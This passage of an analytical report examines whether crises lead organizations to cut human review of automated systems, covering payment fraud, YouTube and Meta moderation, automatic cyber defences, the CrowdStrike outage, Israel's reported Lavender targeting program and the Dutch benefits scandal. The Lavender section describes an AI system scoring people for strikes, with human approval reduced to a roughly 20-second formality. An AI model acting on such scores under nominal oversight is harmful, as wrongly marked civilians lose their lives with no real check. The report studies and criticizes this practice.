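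| Control | Organizations using it | Rated very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
| Call-back to an authorized contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or similar messages | 91% | 53% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties to a wire transfer | 42% | 52% |
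| Dismissing staff who repeatedly fail phishing tests | 35% | 29% |

Respondents rated call-backs highest and dismissal lowest. A passcode works like the question about Vigna's book, except that it is agreed in advance, yet fewer than half of organizations use one. The ratings are the opinions of people who run the controls, and nobody tested whether the controls stopped more fraud. Despite the high figures for call-backs, respondents also described staff who skipped them, so some organizations probably require call-backs but rarely make them.

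Only 17% of organizations use AI against payment fraud. The others mostly say that the technology is immature or too expensive, or that their existing controls and banks are enough. Among organizations using AI, 45% (roughly 35 organizations) reported better detection of deepfakes, based on their own impressions, according to the Association for Financial Professionals (2026).

Simpler automatic controls have worked better. Positive Pay, a service in which a bank compares each check presented with the company's list of checks issued, blocked fraudulent checks, some for more than $100,000, at several organizations. Software does this well because it has an exact record to compare with, which it lacks for a new supplier or a secret acquisition.

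Payment network rules have also added machine checks. Nacha, which sets the rules for the ACH network that carries American direct deposits and bank debits, introduced fraud-monitoring requirements in two stages in March and June 2026. Banks and companies that send payments must now look for signs of fraud such as business email compromise. The rules don't require companies to stop having employees approve payments.

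The survey report also recommends waiting longer before paying and scrutinizing anything described as an emergency. A waiting period causes few problems for most supplier invoices, and it would have interrupted Arup's week of transfers. The association's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) calls vigilance and human judgment "paramount". It opens with a manager who received an urgent payment request by email, apparently from the boss sitting in the next chair.

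According to the association, organizations often tighten validation, improve communication and train staff after an incident. It doesn't give numbers, and the survey covers only one point in time, so we can't tell how many of the controls in the table were added after a fraud. Many treasury departments may have had call-backs for years because of ordinary email fraud.

### Has a deepfake fraud cost an approver their role?

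None of the accounts of Arup, Ferrari, WPP, Fideuram or the Singapore frauds describes a company that responded by letting software approve payments alone. Fideuram's chairman resigned in March 2026, citing personal reasons, but the resignation did not remove human approval of payments. The documented responses and published advice mostly involve more human verification, sometimes with added software.

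The claim that deepfake fraud leads companies to remove human oversight of payments remains a hypothesis. It is plausible, given how people turn against whoever made the last mistake, but the Arup case is not evidence for it. These cases show only that the frauds exposed a weak process, in which one deceived person could send millions.

The lack of examples is only moderate evidence that removal is rare. Companies have good reason to keep their payment controls secret, because disclosing them would help criminals. The survey could also miss reductions in oversight, because a company that raised its threshold for senior sign-off would still count among the 94%. To detect such reductions, researchers would have to ask companies for their thresholds before and after an incident, and for the share of payments that no person examined.

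The cost of keeping an approver may justify automating small, recoverable payments, but it hardly justifies automating a large transfer to a new account abroad. Screening software could reasonably hold such a transfer because the account is new and the amount is unusual. But a payment for a genuine acquisition can look the same, so someone at the company still has to call the finance chief and ask whether the request is real.

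## Content moderation when human reviewers are overwhelmed or absent

YouTube has twice let software delete videos that no person had watched, whereas there is no documented case of a company handing its payments to software in response to the deepfake frauds. YouTube explained both decisions publicly and did not blame its reviewers either time. In 2019 it thought videos were arriving faster than reviewers could handle, and in 2020 the pandemic sent reviewers home.

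### How a video normally comes down

YouTube's software flags videos that may break the site's rules, and a human reviewer watches each one and decides whether it stays. Copies of material that YouTube has already banned are an exception. Engineers turn a banned video into a digital fingerprint, called a "hash", and software deletes matching uploads without human review.

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), human reviewers clear millions of videos every quarter that the software wrongly flagged. Their decisions also train the software, so without them YouTube loses training data as well as a check on the software's mistakes.

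### One copy a second

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killing live on Facebook. Other people copied the video to YouTube, at times as often as once a second. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, which reprints a *Washington Post* account, reports that uploaders added watermarks, resized the clips or turned the people in them into animations so that the digital fingerprints no longer matched.

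Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, worked through the night with senior executives. They decided to bypass the reviewers and let software that detected the most violent parts of a video make the final decision. They also switched off the tool for searching recent uploads. Mohan cited the volume of uploads and the number of altered versions as the reason. In KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings*, an NPR interview, he said YouTube had known the software would also catch videos from legitimate news organizations, which could appeal. He told the *Post* that many harmless videos had disappeared, which he called a "trade-off". YouTube took down tens of thousands of versions of the attack video, but Mohan didn't say how many other videos it removed by mistake.

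It is unclear when human review resumed. It was still suspended when the *Post* published its account, and YouTube said it would remain so until the crisis subsided. A year later, YouTube described human review as its current practice, so the suspension had ended by then.

The volume of uploads only partly explains the decision, because delay was probably a bigger problem than a shortage of reviewers. One upload a second is 3,600 an hour, which sixty reviewers can handle if each upload takes a minute to review, and Google had announced that it would hire up to 10,000 moderators across the company. But the software was also flagging news reports and other footage, which lengthened the queue by an unknown amount, and each copy could spread further while it waited for a reviewer.

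Bypassing the reviewers was reasonable given what the executives knew that night, because YouTube could restore a wrongly deleted news report but could not undo the spread of a massacre video, and people were altering the clips to evade its controls. The executives could have improved the plan by having reviewers check the deleted videos afterward, without slowing removals. Mohan mentioned only appeals, which left publishers to seek correction of wrongful deletions themselves.

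Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too* reached a similar conclusion soon afterward. It accepted that suspending human review may have been appropriate after the Christchurch attack but warned against doing so for all removals, because software can't distinguish a recruitment video from a record of a crime. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses, had already reported losing more than 100,000 videos to YouTube's automated tools.

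### The choice YouTube made in 2020

In March 2020, a year after Christchurch, YouTube extended the practice. It announced that reviewers would stay away from some offices and that software would start removing some videos without human review. Platforms said reviewers could not do the work from home for privacy and legal reasons, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020). YouTube called the change temporary and warned users to expect slower appeals and the removal of some videos that broke no rules.

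In August YouTube described the choice it had faced. It could under-enforce, limiting enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Or it could over-enforce, letting the software remove more videos, knowing that nobody would check many of them and that some would be harmless. YouTube chose to over-enforce, and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

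During the pandemic, YouTube also made creators much less likely to lose a channel because of a software error, though they could still lose a video. A removal normally brings a strike against the channel, and strikes can eventually lead to the channel's removal. YouTube issued no strike for a video that no person had reviewed unless it had very high confidence that the video broke the rules.

### What the appeals can show

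YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, and its software first detected 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). YouTube said the total was more than double that of the previous quarter, but Tubefilter (2020) reports 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, which would make the second-quarter total slightly less than double.

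MyJoyOnline (2020) gives the exact number of appeals, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of videos YouTube put back. The last three rows of the table follow from the others.

| YouTube in 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
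| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals, as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The 50% is probably much higher than the error rate across all 11.4 million removals, because the people who appealed were not a random sample. Someone who posted a harmless video has more reason to appeal than a spammer does.

The 1.4% is closer to a minimum. If the staff who handled appeals judged correctly, YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos. The staff upheld about as many removals as they reversed, and nobody appealed the other 97%. If creators appealed half of all wrongful removals, there were about 320,000 of them, or 2.8% of all removals. If creators appealed only one in ten, there were about 1.6 million, or 14%. The published figures give no reason to prefer either assumption.

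The change between the quarters is more informative. Creators appealed almost the same share of removals in both, but the share that YouTube reversed doubled. Unless the kinds of people who appealed changed a great deal, removals had become less accurate. The increase may understate the problem, because a creator who receives no strike has less reason to appeal. Appeals also don't measure how many harmful videos the software missed, since nobody appeals against a video staying up.

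The number of posts a platform restores is a poor measure of its moderation errors when users can't appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined Instagram's removals of supposed terrorist content. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts and restored 690. In the second, when it offered no appeals, it removed more than 380,000 and restored 70. Counting restorations as errors would make Instagram seem about eight times more accurate in the second quarter, when it had fewer reviewers.

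### The reviewers return

In September 2020, Mohan told the *Financial Times* that YouTube was bringing more reviewers back because machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". He said YouTube had preferred to protect users even if a "slightly higher number" of videos came down, though removals had nearly doubled. An article from The Verge, reposted by MyJoyOnline, called his remarks an "admission of failure". That is unfair to YouTube, which had predicted the mistakes in March and had promised from the start that the arrangement would end. Not every organization makes that promise when it removes human reviewers.

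The *Financial Times*, quoted by Nieman Lab (2020), made the stronger claim that the removals included "a significant proportion that broke no rules". This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the appeals.

Mohan defended the software by pointing out that more than half of the removed videos came down before any user had watched them, and more than 80% before ten views. These figures measure the software's speed but not its accuracy. If it deletes a harmless video before anyone has seen it, no viewer can complain about the mistake.

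### Why Facebook removed too little

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, though many were soon working remotely. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) give the number of posts the company acted on.

| Type of content | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
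|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | about 479,000 |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |

Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president who wrote the report, attributed the declines to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and child exploitation, and it used their decisions to improve the software that finds near-identical copies. But the shortage can't fully explain the declines, because Facebook had acted on 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, and most of the drop from that number came before the first full quarter without normal staffing.

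Rosen instead attributed the rise in hate-speech removals to Facebook's expansion of automated detection in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. The loss of reviewers didn't cause the increase, but it didn't prevent it either, because the software could act on much of this content without them.

The two companies' results differed largely because they handled flagged items differently when no reviewer was available. YouTube changed its default so that flagged videos came down. On Facebook, a post about suicide that needed human judgment apparently stayed up until someone reviewed it.

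Facebook may also have removed too much. It accepted very few appeals that quarter and told users it probably wouldn't review a post a second time, so nobody outside the company can say how many of its 22.5 million hate-speech decisions were wrong. It restored 533,000 of the posts it had removed as terrorist content, about 6%, without any appeal from users. In the previous quarter it restored about 3%, even counting posts restored after appeals.

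### Judging the 2020 decision as of March 2020

YouTube's decision in March 2020 to rely more on automated moderation was sound overall. YouTube knew that its software flagged millions of harmless videos every quarter, but it also knew that its offices were closing regardless, so it could not keep its normal process. Facebook's results show roughly what more cautious automation would have meant, at least for content that depends on human judgment. YouTube also kept appeals open and later assigned extra staff to them.

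YouTube's deliberate choice to accept lower accuracy is harder to defend for violent extremism. Removals in this category rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. When YouTube made this choice, the Syrian Archive's losses had been public for about a year. Investigators may be unable to replace evidence of a war crime, and an uploader in a war zone may be unable to appeal. YouTube was already keeping some unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations without deleting them. It could have done the same with footage that looked like documentation, though some propaganda would then have stayed online for anyone with the link.

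Both of YouTube's decisions look deliberate rather than panicked. The executives named the harm they expected from each course, accepted one kind of error to avoid another and intended to restore the reviewers. YouTube published its full reasoning only in August 2020, when it already knew the results, and it had an interest in making its choices look responsible. But its March announcement had already mentioned the wrongful removals, the slow appeals and the limit on strikes, and a panicked company would have been less likely to plan for its own mistakes.

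### People and AI in 2026

The largest change since then has come without an emergency. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement during the next few years (Meta, 2026). The AI would handle repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People would design and evaluate the systems and still make the most serious decisions, such as those about reports to the police and appeals of disabled accounts. Meta also planned to rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers.

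*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that large language models had replaced half of the requests for human review by the summer. Meta expected AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) goes further than this forecast, which was about tasks, not staff. Informants told the *Financial Times* that the main purpose of the shift to AI was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denies.

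Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. If that is right, keeping a person in every decision would mean more errors and expose more reviewers to disturbing material. But an average can hide failures in particular languages. EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's earlier software for detecting terrorism wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately they judge content in each language.

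Meta employees gave *The Guardian* a less favorable account in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with about half their former staff, and software that misses nuance in languages other than English. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase is weak evidence that Meta's accuracy fell, because more people may have reported takedowns to the group.

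TikTok is also cutting human moderators as it moves to what Elton (2026) calls "AI-first moderation" in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

EFF warned in 2020 that emergency automation tends to outlast the emergency, and in 2026 it concluded that automated moderation had become permanent. The pandemic may have made platforms more comfortable with automation, but YouTube brought reviewers back, and Meta's current plans depend on language models that did not exist in 2020. Better technology and lower costs could have led Meta to the same plans without a pandemic.

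Meta still offers appeals, but one employee told *The Guardian* that even people who know someone at the company struggle to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case. If so, some of the remaining human oversight may exist in name only.

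## Cyber defence and military targeting when people are judged too slow

After the Christchurch attack, YouTube bypassed its reviewers because each copy of the video could spread while it awaited review. Security companies also say that human review is too slow for responding to cyberattacks, and some Israeli officers have said the same about choosing people to bomb in Gaza. Sometimes they are right, but slowness is a reason to remove a reviewer only if the delay does more harm than the mistakes the reviewer would have caught.

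### When waiting protects nothing

Waiting for a person's approval protects nothing if an attack does all its harm before that person can respond. Suppose malicious software takes two minutes to encrypt a company's shared files, and a security analyst takes ten minutes to read the alarm and disconnect the infected laptop. The company loses the files however good the analyst's judgment is. Software that disconnects the laptop after one second saves almost all of them. An analyst who needed only one minute would save about half, so a delay can do serious harm even when the person responds in time to help.

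The software will also disconnect some laptops for no reason. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *L* the loss that an immediate response prevents but a reviewed one does not, and *C* the cost of a wrong response before someone can undo it. Acting without approval is better on average if

**p × L > (1 − p) × C**

*p* has to exceed C / (L + C). The formula assumes that the analyst would reject every false alarm, which slightly overstates the analyst's accuracy. The dollar figures in this table are invented.

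| Automatic response | Loss it prevents (L) | Cost if wrong (C) | Share of alarms that must be genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one laptop | $50,000 | $200 | 0.4% |
| Shut down a hospital's network | $2 million | $5 million | 71% |

An employee whose laptop is disconnected by mistake loses an hour or two, so the software is worth using even if 99 out of 100 alarms are false. Shutting down a hospital's network cuts doctors off from records and test results, and reconnecting it does not undo a delayed operation. A detector that is right half the time is therefore accurate enough for the laptop but far too inaccurate for the hospital. Money is also a poor measure of harm to patients, which is a reason to require the detector to be right more than 71% of the time.

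Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. Someone who can't break into a hospital's network might imitate the signs of a break-in so that the defence software shuts the hospital down. Ghanem's question about whether an adversary can shape a system's inputs matters as much for cyber defence as it does for payments.

A security team can often avoid choosing between speed and human review by letting software take reversible actions first and having a person review them afterward. The software disconnects a laptop at once, and an analyst decides within fifteen minutes whether to reconnect it. Being offline for that long does little harm. A hospital can treat single computers this way and still require a person to approve shutting down the whole network.

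### Who says defenders are too slow

Much of the public case for automated defenses comes from companies that sell them. In *Machine Speed Won*, Vecchi, the chief marketing officer of Mitiga, describes a gap in companies' existing defenses and where "Agentic Runtime Security", which Mitiga sells, would fit. Microsoft's blog post *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (November 2026) warns that attackers can use AI agents to compare software patches, then shows how to build a "governed, agentic defense" from Microsoft's own products. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) more bluntly calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that it can find and remove threats at machine speed.

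Vendors look for problems that their products fit, but they can still be right about a particular problem. Some people who accept their description of the threat are more cautious about the remedy. Yagub Rahimov, an AI security specialist interviewed by Sinkewicz (2026) for *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, thinks that coordinated groups of AI agents may be too fast for human-led defenses, but sees no need to panic. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, worries about the defenders' own software as well as the attackers', and wants security chiefs to settle who has authority over the defenders' software before its decisions outpace human control.

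The incidents cited to argue that people are too slow are often weaker evidence than they look. TechRadar's *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them*, an opinion piece from August 2026, begins with the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which left the carmaker with a £485 million loss a year after a £398 million profit. The loss shows how much an attack can cost, but not that this one was too fast for people or that software acting alone would have stopped it. Showing that would require a timeline of when the first alarm came, when the damage became irreversible, and when someone could have acted.

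### Fast attacks are older than AI

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes the vendors' claims that AI has brought attacks to machine speed and that only AI can stop them (*Machine Speed is a lie*, MalwareTech blog, 2026). Attackers automated their work decades ago. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 million and 16 million computers.

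Large language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Hutchins, who spent more than a decade analyzing criminals' systems, reports that most criminals haven't adopted generative AI because they can buy cheaper and better tools from each other. News coverage gives a different impression because any attack that involves AI makes headlines, while ordinary phishing does not. Security vendors and news sites spent weeks discussing PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a research project at a New York university that nobody had used in an attack.

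This is an example of the availability heuristic, in an industry that profits from it. But Hutchins's own examples support a narrower version of the speed argument. At Slammer's early rate in 2003, the number of infected computers would have grown almost 18,000-fold while an analyst spent two minutes on one alarm, so nobody could have approved the responses one at a time even then. Automatic blocking was therefore justified for some attacks before generative AI existed, and a company does not need a new shock or a new AI product to adopt it.

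Hutchins prefers prevention, and says the measures that stop even the fastest attacks are neither new nor dependent on AI. WannaCry got in through a flaw in a common file-sharing protocol. A computer without that flaw was safe however fast the worm spread, so the analyst's reaction time did not matter. Prevention works less well against undiscovered flaws, or when an employee gives a criminal a password, so companies still need some way to respond to attacks.

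The vendors and Hutchins are partly talking about different kinds of speed. Microsoft's post is about the time attackers need to find a flaw and learn to use it, which AI could shorten from weeks to hours. Hutchins mostly describes how quickly an attack spreads once it has begun. Faster discovery means that companies must install patches sooner, but a person can still approve a patch in an hour, and approval becomes useless only when an attack spreads in seconds.

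### What a faulty automatic update can do

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called the Falcon sensor, which runs on a customer's computers and can stop malicious programs and block harmful files. Customers choose in their settings whether the sensor only reports suspicious activity or also prevents it. If they choose prevention, each action is fully automated, with no human approval. It is unclear how many customers use it this way.

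Before July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its sensor new instructions for recognizing attacks 10 to 12 times a day, to all customers at once, as CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the sensor itself, but they could not delay these instructions.

On July 19, 2024, one of the updates crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*. CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* (2025) reports that the crashes disrupted air travel, health care and business around the world, and that experts called them the largest IT outage ever. The update went out at 04:09 UTC and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

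Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had received it. Many had to be fixed by hand, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025) notes, and it took until July 29 for about 99% of sensors to come back online. An organization that estimates *C* from how fast it can cancel an automatic action may therefore be far too optimistic. It should base the estimate on how long the affected systems will take to recover.

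CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the new instructions, which used 21 input values, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never read it. An automatic checker also approved the update because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would receive all 21 values. CrowdStrike released the instructions partly because it trusted that checker and partly because earlier releases of the same type had worked.

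Requiring customers to approve each update would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. A hospital's IT manager who had to click "approve" 12 times a day couldn't have seen the mismatch, and would soon have stopped looking. Sending the update to a small group first would have exposed the fault, because those computers would have crashed. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

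The need for speed did not justify skipping that step. CrowdStrike designed this type of update to respond quickly to new threats, but also used the same fast channel for routine releases. The July 19 update was a routine release to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and delaying it by an hour would not have made any ongoing attack worse.

CrowdStrike responded with both machine checks and more human control. It now tests these updates like software code and releases them in stages, moving to a larger group only if the previous one shows no problems. Customers can choose where and when the updates arrive. By the following summer they could also set separate schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical machines, or lock a computer to a particular version, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). The sensor can detect when a computer keeps crashing and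 switch it to a safe mode without waiting for a person.

A machine's failure therefore led to more human authority in one place and more software authority in another. The customer's new control lets a hospital decide for itself whether to delay updates to its critical machines, though doing so also delays protection against new attacks.

### Lavender

On October 7, 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. The most serious allegation that a shock led an organization to stop checking a machine's decisions concerns the war that followed. Abraham (2024) made it in *‘Lavender’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

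The officers said the Lavender program gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on traits that known members share. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", signaled when a marked person had entered the family home, where the army could bomb them.

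In earlier wars, the officers said, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check evidence that the person held such a position, then find their address and when they were there. After October 7, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be attacked at home, whatever their rank. The old procedure had worked for a few dozen people but was too slow for tens of thousands.

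According to Abraham, the army had previously used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it had marked 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why it had marked someone. An officer Abraham calls B. described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. B. said this check added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

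A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. The true number could be higher, because the sample measured accuracy at one score threshold and provides little evidence about people marked only at a lower one. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when there were too few targets. Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defense workers.

### The military's denial

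The IDF, Israel's military, rejected these claims in a statement to *The Guardian*. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that the "system" in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who likewise describe such tools as only a very preliminary part of target selection.

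Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers, under pressure, spend 20 seconds on it. The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. An article in the AI Incident Database also quotes an earlier IDF statement acknowledging "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but those tools could select buildings, so the statement does not contradict the denial about people.

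The claim about 20-second reviews depends on the officers' anonymous testimony, which Fortune (2024) could not verify. Later analyses often repeat this testimony, so they do not independently confirm it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The reports on Lavender challenged its author's earlier view that such tools played a limited role. Records of how long reviews took and how many targets analysts rejected would settle much of the dispute, but Sylvia (2025) notes that the IDF has not let outsiders examine its systems.

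Human Rights Watch adds a technical objection that applies however long the reviews take. The tool in the presentation learns from people whom the army already suspects, then searches the rest of the population for others like them. It has no confirmed list of civilians to learn from, which makes much of its output guesswork. A book by the unit's commander suggests that changing phones or addresses often, or belonging to a chat group with a suspect, could raise someone's score, but people in a war zone do these things for ordinary reasons. The laws of war also presume that a person is a civilian, while the tool's scoring assumes that everyone is a possible target to some degree.

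Human Rights Watch concludes that Israeli forces violated the laws of war if they acted on the scores without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, goes further, presenting an analysis that finds Lavender itself violates international humanitarian law.

### How approval can remain while its content shrinks

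Human Rights Watch does not classify Lavender as an autonomous weapon, because a person makes and carries out each decision to attack. The army therefore formally kept a human in the loop. But if the officers are right, they still approved each target but did so by listening to a recording and deciding whether the voice was male, where they once had to decide whether the evidence showed that the person was a senior commander.

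That check could catch a mistake only when the person on the list was a woman. The army assumed any such listing was an error because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. If Lavender wrongly marked a man because he had the same name as a militant, or used a phone that had once belonged to one, the check would not catch the mistake. For those men the oversight was nominal, and giving the officer two minutes instead of 20 seconds would have changed nothing unless the officer also looked at the intelligence.

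Other people had made the important decisions, and an officer who approved a single strike could not change them. Those who set the threshold and accepted a 10% error rate determined how many people would be on the list and roughly how many of them would be there by mistake. Two of the officers also said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies this, saying that it makes no such assessments by category.

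Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes the same danger in a report on drone swarms for disaster response. An organization turns a principle such as human control into a procedure, and then into a prompt on an operator's screen. The operator remains formally responsible but may lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. The machine's speed contributes to this. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* observes that an army that generates targets rapidly also needs to authorize them rapidly. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) notes that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, so thousands of separately approved strikes can add up to destruction that nobody approved as a whole.

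### Were the reviewers too slow?

The speed argument applies only when harm would happen before a person could respond, as with an incoming rocket. One officer defended the short reviews by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", but a suspected junior militant asleep at home is not about to attack in the next few minutes, and killing the wrong person cannot be undone. In the formula, *L* is small for most individual targets and *C* is very large.

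The officers say they stopped checking targets' identities, but the army could have done this days before "Where's Daddy?" signalled that a target was home. A defender of the policy could argue that a militant who survives tonight may fight tomorrow and that the army might not find him again, but this is only a reason to act quickly once he is home.

The number of targets was a more serious obstacle to human review than the speed of any attack. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, it would take 100 analysts working 12-hour days about a month. An hour may be less than the old procedure required, and the army may not have had 100 analysts to spare. But the army created the backlog by deciding to include junior members, and it could have attacked fewer people, whereas YouTube did not choose how many copies of the Christchurch video people uploaded.

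### Did the attack of October 7 cause the change?

The wish to remove the reviewers predated the attack, and so did the solution, as Kingdon's theory would predict. In a book published under a pen name in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and proposed a machine that could produce tens of thousands of them. The commander wrote that people would still decide whether to attack. In May 2021 the army first used a tool for rating people in Gaza.

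The May 2021 fighting is a useful comparison because the army had the technology but had not just suffered a surprise attack on the scale of October 2023. If Abraham's sources are right that Lavender was only an aid until that month, the technology alone did not make officers stop checking. But the 2023 war was also much larger and had different aims, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shock from the effects of those differences.

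Political pressure rose within days. Ben Daniel cites a *Yedioth Ahronoth* account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By November 10, the army said it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war. Those figures include buildings, so they do not measure how much the army relied on Lavender, but they fit B.'s memory of superiors shouting for more targets.

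The attack also seems to have changed whom officers trusted. B. trusted statistics far more than the judgment of a soldier who had just lost a friend, and said that everyone there had lost someone on October 7. In the experiments on blame, people turned away from whoever had just made a mistake, whereas B. distrusted soldiers' judgment because they were grieving. Grief could also have affected the people who decided how far to rely on Lavender. B. may also have been justifying the practice afterward.

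If the officers' account is accurate, the army tested a sample before it relied on Lavender more widely. But the test measured only how often the program was right, not how many of the wrongly marked people a full review would have saved, which the army needed to know before it gave up that review. The attack probably explains when the army stopped checking and how many people that affected. It doesn't explain the belief that human judgment was a bottleneck, because the head of the unit had published that view two years earlier.

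## Benefit enforcement after a fraud scandal

Lavender's reviewers reportedly had about 20 seconds for each target. Dutch tax officials had far longer, pursuing parents over childcare benefits for years, but still wrongly treated about 26,000 of them as fraudsters. The common account, which attributes the affair to an algorithm and traces it to a fraud exposed in 2013, leaves out much of what happened.

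### From a broadcast to a crackdown

In April 2013, Dutch broadcasters exposed a scheme in which gangs registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses where they did not live and claimed healthcare and housing allowances in their names. The loss was reportedly €5.6 million. The scheme worked because the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, paid allowances before checking claims.

The exposure was close to a textbook focusing event. MPs demanded action, and the state secretary responsible, Frans Weekers, survived a motion of no confidence. The tax authority set up a team to pursue "facilitators", the agencies and advisers suspected of helping groups commit fraud. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an especially significant tightening of enforcement that year in response to the Bulgarian case.

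Parents often had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and fines could reach 100% of the supposed fraud. Many parents had made only simple administrative errors. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary investigation concluded that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

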